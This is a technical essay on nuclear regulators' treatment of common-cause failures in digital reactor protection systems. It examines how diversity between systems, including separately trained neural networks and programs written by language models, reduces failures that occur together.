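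The qualitative assessment comes from Supplement 1 to Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22, which the NRC published in May 2018. It concerns digital changes that an owner may be able to make without a licence amendment. The owner uses the system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating experience to argue, without calculating a probability, that a common-cause failure is much less likely than the failures already covered in the plant's safety report.

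A learned component could do well on design features, for example if simple equipment limited what it could do. Development quality is harder to argue because the usual standards assume that people wrote the program. Good operating experience can sometimes make up for doubts about the other two factors, but a newly trained network has no operating experience. Even so, this is the easiest route for a learned component that does more than provide information. The power control that Idaho National Laboratory tried on PUR-1 would probably fall into the middle grade if installed in a power plant, since it can change reactor power.

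Connections can move a system into a higher grade, because the applicant must assess connected systems by the methods suited to the most important of them. NEI asked why this should apply when data flow only from a safety system to a less important one. The NRC replied that shared information can be a source of failure, and declined to write a general exemption. An owner who feeds protection-system data to an advisory network over a one-way link would therefore still have to justify that specific design.

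### The complaint that diversity keeps out safer equipment

Besides questioning the size of the risk, Campbell complained that compulsory diversity slowed the adoption of equipment that would make plants safer. The extra cost and complexity of engineering and maintaining a second, different system discouraged owners from replacing obsolete analogue controls. He also thought the NRC read Criterion 22 too narrowly, since the criterion mentions diversity as one example of a design technique.

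Campbell wanted the NRC to accept modern hazard analysis as an alternative. He cited research in which engineering teams received digital designs with known defects, some of which had caused real events. The teams weren't told about the defects but found them. This is encouraging, but such tests can't measure how often the same methods miss faults that nobody has discovered yet.

NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) turned the idea into a procedure. Engineers draw the system as a set of feedback loops and look for unsafe control actions, such as failing to start a pump when the core needs water. If the same unsafe action could occur in several redundant channels, they treat it as a common-cause failure. They then identify its possible causes and choose a countermeasure for each, with more effort where the risk is higher.

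The first half of this would work for a neural network, because engineers don't need to know anything about its parameters to see that overestimating the fuel's margin during a leak is dangerous. The second half would be much harder, because a network's wrong answer may have no separate cause to counter.

The old policy did not stop digital upgrades altogether. The NRC listed protection systems it had approved under that policy for the Oconee and Diablo Canyon plants, more limited systems at Wolf Creek, Hope Creek and Browns Ferry, and several new reactor designs. The list is not enough to judge how much the policy discouraged upgrades, since it leaves out any that owners dropped because of the cost.

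The NRC's staff accepted part of what the industry wanted. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, defended the existing policy as successful but asked the Commission to let applicants use risk calculations to show that they did not need an automatic diverse backup. He rejected calculations that claim a lower probability of common-cause failure because of good design, since there was too little experience to support such numbers for the most important systems. When NEI objected to a draft demand that hazard analyses be "correct and complete", the NRC answered that diversity is needed because no one can ensure that a design is free of common-cause failure. An applicant who wants less diversity has to supply some other reason for confidence. In the final guidance, the NRC asks for an analysis that is "sufficiently" correct and complete.

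The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an independent panel of experts that advises the Commission, also reviewed the plan and called it a reasonable approach in *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022). It mainly wanted the parts of the 1993 policy left out of the new text to stay in force. The committee listed failures that software had introduced, including processors that lock up silently and programs that do not finish their safety calculations within a cycle. It wanted a sound architecture of independent divisions as the primary defence, and a manual backup that does not depend on software.

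A neural network with fixed weights should rarely overrun its cycle, because it does the same amount of arithmetic every time. Its characteristic failure is a wrong output produced on time. A watchdog timer, which the NRC gives as an example of a measure other than diversity, would detect a locked-up processor but not this failure.

The committee may review fewer applications in future. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), a rule announced in November focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. A neural network in a protection system would almost certainly still qualify for review.

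### The risk-informed path

The Commission approved the staff's plan, with edits, on 25 May 2023 in SRM-SECY-22-0076. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gave NRC staff the new wording and confirmed that the unchanged parts of the 1993 policy still applied, as the ACRS had asked. Applicants may now use best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach or both. They must show that they can reasonably prevent or mitigate a common-cause failure, or that it is not risk significant. They must provide a diverse means only if the failure is risk significant and their other measures are inadequate.

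The staff had refused NEI's request to make point 4 depend on risk, arguing that without independent controls operators could not step in after a failure. The Commission kept point 4 but added an exception, in the mark-up of the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, that lets an applicant propose an alternative if the plant's design is equally safe. The revised guidance of May 2024 explains how to apply the policy.

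To count as not risk significant, a common-cause failure must add less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage, and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity. As a rough calculation,

increase in core damage frequency = f × P × q,

where f is how often per year the plant needs the function, P is the probability that the common-cause failure disables it, and q is the probability that everything else that could prevent core damage then fails too. The simplest method is to set P to 1.

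Suppose q is 1 in 200. If the plant needs the function only after an accident expected once in 10,000 years, the increase is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which is within the limit. If the function is a reactor trip needed once a year, the increase is 5 × 10⁻³ per year, or 5,000 times the limit. Other defences would have to fail less than once in 5,000 times to meet the limit. The new path therefore helps most with functions plants rarely need, and does little to weaken the case for a diverse way of tripping the reactor.

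With P set to 1, the result is the same whether the function runs on relays, ordinary software or a neural network. A network that passes could fail on every demand without adding much to the calculated risk, so the function contributes little to the plant's calculated safety, and an owner might question whether the network is worth the effort. The applicant would also have to deal separately with anything harmful the network might do when it isn't needed.

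Reviewers may accept a value of P below 1 if the applicant can justify it as conservative. In the reactor-trip example, P would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. The network that missed 5 of 100 accidents has a P of about 0.05, which is 250 times too high. Reviewers would resist even an excellent test result. When NEI asked the NRC to accept best-estimate values for conventional systems, the agency replied that the available data did not support them, and there are far fewer data for learned components.

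### Two proposals still pending

So far these changes have altered the NRC's policy and guidance, but two proposals would also alter its regulations. The first is a December 2025 plan to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603. The 1991 edition now in force has no clause on common-cause failure. Clause 5.16, new in the 2018 edition, begins by requiring that the design and development of a safety system address any common-cause failure that could degrade or defeat its function.

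The NRC proposes to make only that first sentence binding. The rest of the clause lists ways of addressing the failure, and the NRC would treat it as guidance because the list is incomplete and lacks the flexibility that the Commission approved in 2023. Applicants must already do this work under existing policy, so the immediate effect would be small. But the clause applies to any source of common-cause failure, which for a network would include a gap in the training data as well as a fault in the code. Comments closed on 17 February 2026, and as of early December there appears to be no public sign of a final rule.

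The second proposal is the licensing overhaul that the NRC (2026) announced on 1 July. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), it would let applicants depart from the general design criteria without a formal exemption and seek alternatives to more of the codes and standards in the regulations. It would not directly rewrite the common-cause failure policy, but both changes would help an applicant whose learned component fits none of the existing standards. The applicant would still have to persuade the NRC that the alternative was safe.

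This proposal is not final either. Comments closed on 31 August. In October the NRC completed a narrower rule on using test data from government demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the narrower rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order behind both rules, so the overhaul was still pending in October. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. For now, an applicant has to satisfy the 2023 policy and the parts of the 1993 policy still in force.

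One provision of the overhaul could cause difficulty for learned components. To change its plant without asking the NRC first, an owner must show, among other things, that the change causes no more than a minimal increase in certain risks. The proposal would let owners show this with quantitative risk results. An owner that replaced ordinary software with a neural network would need a failure probability for that calculation, unless it assumed that the network always fails. The NRC's staff do not yet trust such probabilities even for the software that plants already use.

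## Diversity between systems and how much it buys

When a plant would not survive a common-cause failure, the usual remedy is to add a second system, different enough that one fault is unlikely to defeat both. The applicant and the regulator then have to agree on what counts as different and how much safer the second system makes the plant. If the systems failed independently, their failure probabilities could simply be multiplied, so two systems that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million. Experiments and theory in the 1980s showed that separately written programs can fail together much more often than independence would predict.

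### Six kinds of diversity

Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) divides diversity into six kinds. The NRC still refers its reviewers to the report, which it calls NUREG/CR-6303.

| Kind | What differs | Reactor example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The technology or approach | An analogue trip system behind a digital one |
| Equipment | The hardware | Two trip computers with different families of processor |
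| Functional | The physical means of protection | Dropping the control rods, or injecting boron to absorb neutrons |
| Human | The people and organisations | Two companies each design one of the systems |
| Signal | The quantities measured | Detecting a pressure surge in a boiling-water reactor from the rise in neutrons as well as from the pressure |
| Software | The program | Two separately designed programs that decide when to trip |

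Within each kind of diversity, Preckshot ranked the options by how much they help. For signals, measuring two quantities by different physical effects helps most, and adding a second set of the same sensors helps least. For software, using different algorithms helps most, and using different programming languages helps least because modern languages offer much the same features.

Some differences between systems are only apparent. Two suppliers may use the same chips, or even buy the same circuit board from a third company and relabel it. Two different computers may run the same program. Some engineers used to make one system signal a trip by switching a current off and the other by switching it on, but in software a single extra instruction can reverse a signal, so this difference means little. Diversity can also reduce quality. A company new to nuclear work adds diversity, but it may make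 basic errors that an experienced one would avoid.

An applicant has to combine several kinds of diversity. Preckshot thought a non-digital backup would easily count as diverse from a digital system. Two digital systems on different computers from different manufacturers would also need different software, or some difference in both function and signals. If one developer built both on similar equipment, the systems would need different software and either different functions or different signals. These differences count only if the two systems are also independent. If one can disable the other through a shared data link, the analyst has to assume that they fail together.

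### Turning diversity into a score

Preckshot did not say how much diversity is enough. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to answer that in the NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010). They surveyed nuclear plants outside the US, along with spacecraft, airliners, chemical plants and railways, and derived three strategies.

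- Strategy A uses different technologies, such as a computerised system with an analogue backup. The main example was Sizewell B in the UK.
- Strategy B uses different digital approaches. One system might run a program on an ordinary processor, while the other uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task.
- Strategy C uses variations on one approach, such as two different microprocessors.

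All three also require differences in function, signals and development teams.

The researchers then devised a score. They split equipment diversity in two, which gave seven kinds of diversity with 25 options between them. Each option has a weight w based on its rank. Where there are three options the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and where there are four they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Each kind of diversity has its own weight W, based on how often fifteen existing designs and published positions used it. The score is

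S = (1/2.71) × Σ W × (sum of w for the options used),

where 2.71 is the average for those fifteen. A score of 1 therefore means an average amount of diversity, and the researchers made it the pass mark.

The worked example is a pressurised-water reactor whose protection system runs on microprocessors. The existing system gets credit for two functional options (0.500 + 0.333, with W = 0.600), two signal options (0.500 + 0.333, with W = 0.867) and one option for different program logic (0.400, with W = 0.733). The total is 1.52, and dividing by 2.71 gives a score of 0.56. The owner therefore adds an analogue backup from another manufacturer that measures a different quantity, the water level in the pressuriser. A diverse backup proposed for a real US plant scored 1.24.

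The arithmetic is precise but rests on the weak assumption that engineers use a kind of diversity often because it works. W measures how often each kind is used, and no part of the formula is based on failure counts. The pass mark is also odd because it is an average of fifteen designs, some of which must score at or below it. Applying the weights to the report's summary of its strategies gives about 1.4 for Strategy A, 1.3 for Strategy B and 0.98 for Strategy C, which would narrowly fail although the researchers consider it adequate. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that an applicant should not rely on it alone.

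The checklist also predates learned components and has no entry for training data, so two neural networks could meet every condition of Strategy C even if both were trained with the same simulator.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The best-known measurement of the benefit of diversity comes from outside the nuclear industry. In the early 1980s some engineers favoured N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and their outputs are put to a vote. The Airbus A310 already used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and researchers had proposed the method for reactor shutdown. Its advocates assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. If so, each version could be less reliable than a program running alone would have to be, and one writer suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

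In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that decided from radar reflections whether to launch a missile interceptor, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. All 27 worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each student had 15 sample cases for debugging, and the finished program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student.

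The researchers ran every version on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results for an input was wrong, although only one of them was the launch decision. The inputs represented unusual events. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 joint failures. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

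The shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be zero as well as 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. The shared failures that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so the shared failures did not come from one university's teaching.

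Using several versions still made failures much rarer. On average, a single program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while a majority of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, nearly twenty times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one input in a million, more than 600 times fewer than a single program.

### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the results.

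The critics mainly complained that the students had worked too casually. Avizienis thought his own stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not be enough for life-critical software. But their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates, and the critics had no experiment showing that a stricter process makes failures independent.

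The critics also said that they had obtained different results. In one UCLA study, six programs had contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that this study had not tested independence, which concerns whether programs fail on the same input, and that quite different faults can make them do so. A larger NASA study, which Kelly worked on, did test independence, using 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, and the researchers also rejected it. Their paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that hardware is a poor guide here because parts that wear out can fail independently, but design faults need not.

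Joseph raised a better point about what counts as a failure. If two versions are wrong in different ways, the system can detect that they disagree and do something safe. Swedish railway signals, for example, turned red when two programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson answered that a program which produces no result when one is needed has also failed. Joseph's point also carries less weight for a reactor trip, because the output is either "trip" or "don't trip", so two programs that both miss an accident will always agree.

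The students were inexperienced and their programs were small, at most about 1,000 lines, which limits what the experiment shows about nuclear software. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. The experiment still shows that working separately does not guarantee independent failures.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically how this can happen even if the teams never communicate. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write for a job, and defined θ(x) as the chance that a program picked at random from them fails on input x. θ(x) is near zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

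Two teams work separately, so for a given input x the chance that both programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x). To get the chance for a typical demand, average this over the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, because both are more likely to fail on the hard inputs.

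Suppose a protection system faces 1,000 equally likely kinds of demand. Every program works on 990 of them, and a randomly chosen program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 10. A single program then fails on an average of one demand in 1,000. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together on one demand in a million, but the actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. Adding the second program therefore makes the system a tenth as likely to fail, rather than a thousandth. If every program were certain to fail on those 10 kinds of demand, a second one would add nothing.

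In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, averaged over all possible pairs. The square of the average failure rate is only about 0.5 in a million, so nearly all the joint failures come from the variance. If either of two such programs could trip a reactor, adding the second would cut missed trips by a factor of about 54, compared with about 1,400 if their failures were independent.

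Voting can make a system less reliable than a single version. If each version fails on input x with probability θ, a majority vote among three fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is higher than θ when θ is between one-half and 1. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) gave a condition for several versions to be more reliable than one. Two systems that can each trip the reactor alone both fail with probability θ², which is never more than θ, but they cause more false trips.

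### Choosing methods that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own pattern of hard inputs, θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and the result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

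The covariance measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so deliberate diversity can do better than independence if each method is strong where the other is weak.

In the example above, each method has ten hard kinds of demand out of 1,000. The joint result depends on how many they share.

| Two programs | Both fail on |
|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 1 demand in 1,000,000 |
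| Same method, same ten hard demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| Different methods, two hard demands in common | 1 in 50,000 |
| Different methods, none in common | None |
| Different methods, same ten hard demands, and B fails on half of them | 1 in 2,000 |

The last row illustrates Preckshot's warning about inexperienced companies numerically. The plant can be less safe with a different but much worse second system than with two systems built by the better method.

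The model also supports the high value engineers place on using different signals and functions. A program that monitors coolant pressure and one that monitors neutrons receive different numbers during the same accident, so a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Two programs that read the same sensors don't have that advantage, however different their code. Neither different signals nor different code helps if both trip settings come from the same mistaken accident analysis, which is Campbell's point about shared requirements.

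The covariance for a real pair of protection systems is unknown and close to impossible to measure. Suppose each system fails on one demand in 10,000. If they failed independently, both would fail together on one demand in 100 million. If the true figure were one in a million, a hundred times worse, testers would still need about a million realistic demands on average to see one joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such high reliabilities, and that subjective arguments are not strong enough to replace experimental evidence.

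### The EPR and its backup

In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators issued a joint statement about the instrumentation of the EPR, the reactor whose protection system EDF and AREVA described for the UK. They objected to the many complex connections between its control system and its safety systems. They reasoned that a safety system meant to protect the plant when the control system fails should not fail along with it. This requires independence between the systems, which diversity cannot replace. The regulators asked the plant owners and AREVA to improve the design.

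In the UK, the designers added a non-computerised safety system that can trip the reactor and start the main safety functions without software, so a software fault shared by all the computerised systems would not defeat it. At the Finnish EPR, Olkiluoto 3, the main safety system runs on processors and the backup uses FPGAs, which is why the Oak Ridge researchers used it as their main example of Strategy B. An FPGA does not run a program as a processor does, but engineers still write its logic in a specialised language and can make mistakes in it, so the British backup gives stronger protection against software faults. The NRC's 2024 guidance counts FPGA logic as software.

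### Credit without a number

Regulators have responded by requiring diversity without quantifying its benefit. Current NRC guidance lets an applicant drop a common-cause failure from the D3 analysis if the system contains enough diversity. Each diverse part must be able to perform every safety function by itself, and must be reliable in the conditions where the plant would need it. The parts must not share a power supply, memory or communication link whose failure could stop the safety function, or any engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect them all.

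Reviewers either accept the diversity and stop considering joint failure, or give the diversity no credit. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that some chance of joint failure nearly always remains, so the rule is a practical judgement that the remaining chance is small enough. The ban on shared tools could be the hardest condition for two neural networks to meet, because a simulator that generated training data for both, or the software that trained them, would plausibly count as a shared engineering tool.

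The industry would like diversity to depend more on calculated benefit. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) complained that owners are expected to add expensive diversity to fix every shared software fault, even where the fault would hardly change the risk of core damage. They proposed comparing designs by risk and cost, for example to decide whether to make whole divisions different or only units within them. This can identify functions that matter too little to justify a second system. For functions that matter more, the calculation needs the probability that both systems fail together, which depends on the covariance that nobody can measure.

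An applicant whose main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and whose backup fails on one in 100 therefore can't multiply the two rates and claim that both fail together on only one in a million. The applicant has to argue that the systems differ in ways that leave few demands hard for both. For conventional software, that argument rests largely on judgement, because no one can afford to commission the hundreds of versions of a protection program needed to estimate θ(x). With neural networks, a developer can train hundreds of versions and count how often they fail together.

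## Whether separately trained networks fail independently

Training a second network takes few resources, so researchers can measure how often networks built for the same job fail together. Most have studied networks that classify images or answer questions, and very few have studied sensor data like a reactor's. The networks nearly always failed together far more often than independent ones would. In the most detailed experiment, a second network removed only a fifth to two-fifths of the first one's failures.

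### How to measure shared failure

Suppose two networks each fail on a fraction p of demands, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same demands. Then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

This is Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula, rewritten for two equally reliable networks. When p is much smaller than ρ, the pair fails about ρ times as often as one network alone. If each network fails on one demand in 1,000 and ρ is 0.5, both fail on about one in 2,000. If they failed independently, both would fail on one in a million. Making each network more reliable does not change the ratio of the pair's failure rate to a single network's unless ρ also falls. For comparison, Knight and Leveson's results for student programs imply an average ρ of about 0.02.

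*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a closely related measure, error consistency, to compare image classifiers with each other and with people. It starts from the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, then corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate would agree by chance on 82% of images (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. When the two are equally accurate, κ equals ρ.

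### Image classifiers

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) compared pairs of image classifiers whose training differed by varying amounts. Pairs that differed only in their random starting parameters shared the most errors, and pairs trained on different datasets shared the fewest.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, measured ρ directly. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, or to sort small pictures of animals and machines into ten classes. The two networks in a pair learned from either the same images or separate halves of the collection. Their architectures (arrangements of layers) were either the same or different, as were their methods of setting the starting parameters. The team ran each combination ten times.

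Changing the architecture or the starting method moved ρ by about 0.01. Separating the training data had a larger effect. The last two columns below show what the formula gives for the team's results.

| Task and pair | ρ | Each network fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, only the random seed differs | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters, data, architecture and starting method differ | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
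| Pictures, only the random seed differs | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% | 7.7% |
| Pictures, data, architecture and starting method differ | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% | 11% |

In the second row, for example, the probability that both networks fail is 0.104² + 0.58 × 0.104 × 0.896 = 0.065. Adding a second network cuts failures from 10.4% to 6.5%, whereas independent failures would have cut them to 1.1%. Training on separate data lowered the correlation between failures for letters, but it also made each network less accurate, and the two effects cancelled out. For pictures, the more diverse pair failed together more often than the less diverse one.

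Gottschalk and colleagues then sorted the letters by how uncertain the two networks were. Among the most uncertain eighth, the more diverse pair had a correlation of 0.27. Among the most confident half, it was 0.98 or higher. Mislabelled letters may explain part of this, since every good network would appear to fail on them. Even so, agreement between two confident networks provides much less assurance than it seems to.

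The team also trained five networks together with a penalty for sharing errors. A moderate penalty lowered the average correlation from 0.70 to 0.53 and each network's accuracy from about 92% to 88%. The share of letters that at least one network got right rose from 96% to 97%. A much stronger penalty lowered the correlation to 0.43 but left one network only 39% accurate.

The lowest correlations came from giving the networks different inputs. Each of five networks was given a view of a three-dimensional handwritten digit from a different angle, and their average correlation was about 0.25. The digit dataset was smaller, and single networks were only 70% to 82% accurate on it, so the comparison with the letter results is rough.

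All these networks fail far too often for a protection system, and nobody knows whether ρ would stay the same for networks that fail on one demand in 10,000. Better training might remove the errors unique to each network before the shared ones, which would raise ρ.

### The few studies of sensor data and control

Early evidence came from adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network fail. Inputs altered to fool one network often fool another, which would seldom happen if the networks had unrelated weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found this with networks that play Atari games, including networks trained by different algorithms. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) reports that inputs built to fool one architecture cut another's accuracy by 38.2% or 42.8%, depending on the method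 of attack. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020), inputs aimed at one type of network raised another's error in predicting share prices by 23.4%.

A reactor's sensors are unlikely to produce inputs designed to fool a network. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested conditions closer to those in a plant. They searched for small, physically realistic disturbances, such as a slight shift in a robot's position, that led a learned controller into an unsafe state. They then tried the same disturbed states on controllers trained with other algorithms for the same simulated robot. Between 13% and 98% of the states also made the second controller unsafe, depending on the pair. The 13% came from two controllers for a hopping robot. Random disturbances made the second of these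 unsafe only 0.41% of the time, so even this pair seems to have shared many weak points.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model to predict Californian house prices from a table of numbers, which resembles a set of sensor readings more than a photograph does. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors. The errors of two neural networks were strongly correlated with each other, and also correlated with those of linear regression, a much simpler method. One likely reason is that the table omits things that affect a house's price, so any model that uses it will misjudge the same houses. Two networks in a plant would similarly share an error if their sensors could not distinguish two conditions.

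Li and colleagues also trained eight models that each lacked a different input, and the models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated. Two protection networks that share nineteen of their twenty sensors would probably gain little independence from the one that differs.

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found the same problem in infectious disease forecasting, where highly correlated errors kept combined forecasts well short of what independent models could achieve. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses groups of networks to find faults in machinery. Its method assumes that the networks' predictions are independent, which the paper describes as "not strictly valid" because the networks all learn from the same dataset.

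One result suggests that architecture may matter more for sensor data than it did for letters. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on data with simulated faults. When the monitored process changed behaviour and some readings went missing, error rose by 9% for an older type of network and by 87,000% for TimesFM, a large pre-trained forecaster. Accuracy on clean data barely predicted which models would withstand the faults. The benchmark did not measure how often two models fail together, but a pair with such different weaknesses might well do so less often than the image results suggest.

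*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, found no method for identifying common-cause failures across networks or defending against them. There still appears to be no published measurement of joint failure between networks trained for reactor protection.

### Language models and the programs they write

The largest studies concern language models, the networks behind chat assistants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Pairs from the same company agreed more, but only by 2 to 7 percentage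 points once the researchers controlled for other factors. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

This measure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it does not show how often that happens. A trip decision can be missed in only one way, so the frequency of joint failure matters more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models compose their answers, then picked the most diverse groups of five. A majority vote in these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in equally capable groups. But all five models were wrong on only 0.39 fewer questions per 100, so most of the benefit would not carry over to a system in which any one network can trip the reactor. The researchers think the gain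 was modest partly because current models differ so little.

A vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but this is little evidence for a system that trips on any one signal, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. Such a system would also cause far more false trips than a vote.

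Language models also write ordinary programs, so a supplier could use several to produce different versions of a protection program cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the same kind of 200-case acceptance test. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

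Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which a nuclear test programme would almost certainly have rejected. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting also helped very unevenly, because it removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes but not one that two of them share. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest averaged about 416 failures, close to the worst group's 419.

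Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested more varied tasks, using twelve models and five languages on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, or 27% if one model wrote all three. Changing the language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, but one of the two reached 0.98 alone.

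When Nogueira and colleagues read some of the faulty programs, they found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, mostly because they used overall totals instead of checking how values were arranged on a grid. Two such programs could look diverse in a short test and still fail together on a demand that the test left out.

The two studies report different results for stronger models. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' programs overlapped less with those of other models. The measures differ, and neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether models' failures will become more alike as the models improve. Either way, buying from two companies is weak protection against shared failures, because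 companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes start from the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026).

### Which differences help most

Preckshot's six kinds of diversity can be applied to networks, though not one-to-one. The table ranks the main choices for a second component from most to least promising.

| What differs | Nearest nuclear kind | Evidence |
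|---|---|---|
| Method: no training on data | Design | Strong argument, hardly any measurements |
| Input signals | Signal | ρ of about 0.25 with different views; little gain when most inputs overlap |
| Training data | Software and human | ρ fell from 0.71 to 0.58 and from 0.73 to 0.65, but accuracy fell too |
| Training objective | Functional, if the network estimates a different quantity | A penalty for shared errors gave a small net gain |
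| Architecture | Software | No effect from small changes; unlike designs may help with faulty sensors |
| Random seed | None | ρ stayed above 0.7 |

The case for ranking an untrained method first rests more on argument than on measurement. A fixed rule, such as a trip at a set pressure, cannot fail because of a gap in the training data. A simple method can still share the networks' errors if it learns from the same data. The linear regression in the house-price study was trained on the same table as the networks and made many of the same errors. A fixed rule can also fail together with the network it backs up if both rely on the same sensor or the same mistaken accident analysis.

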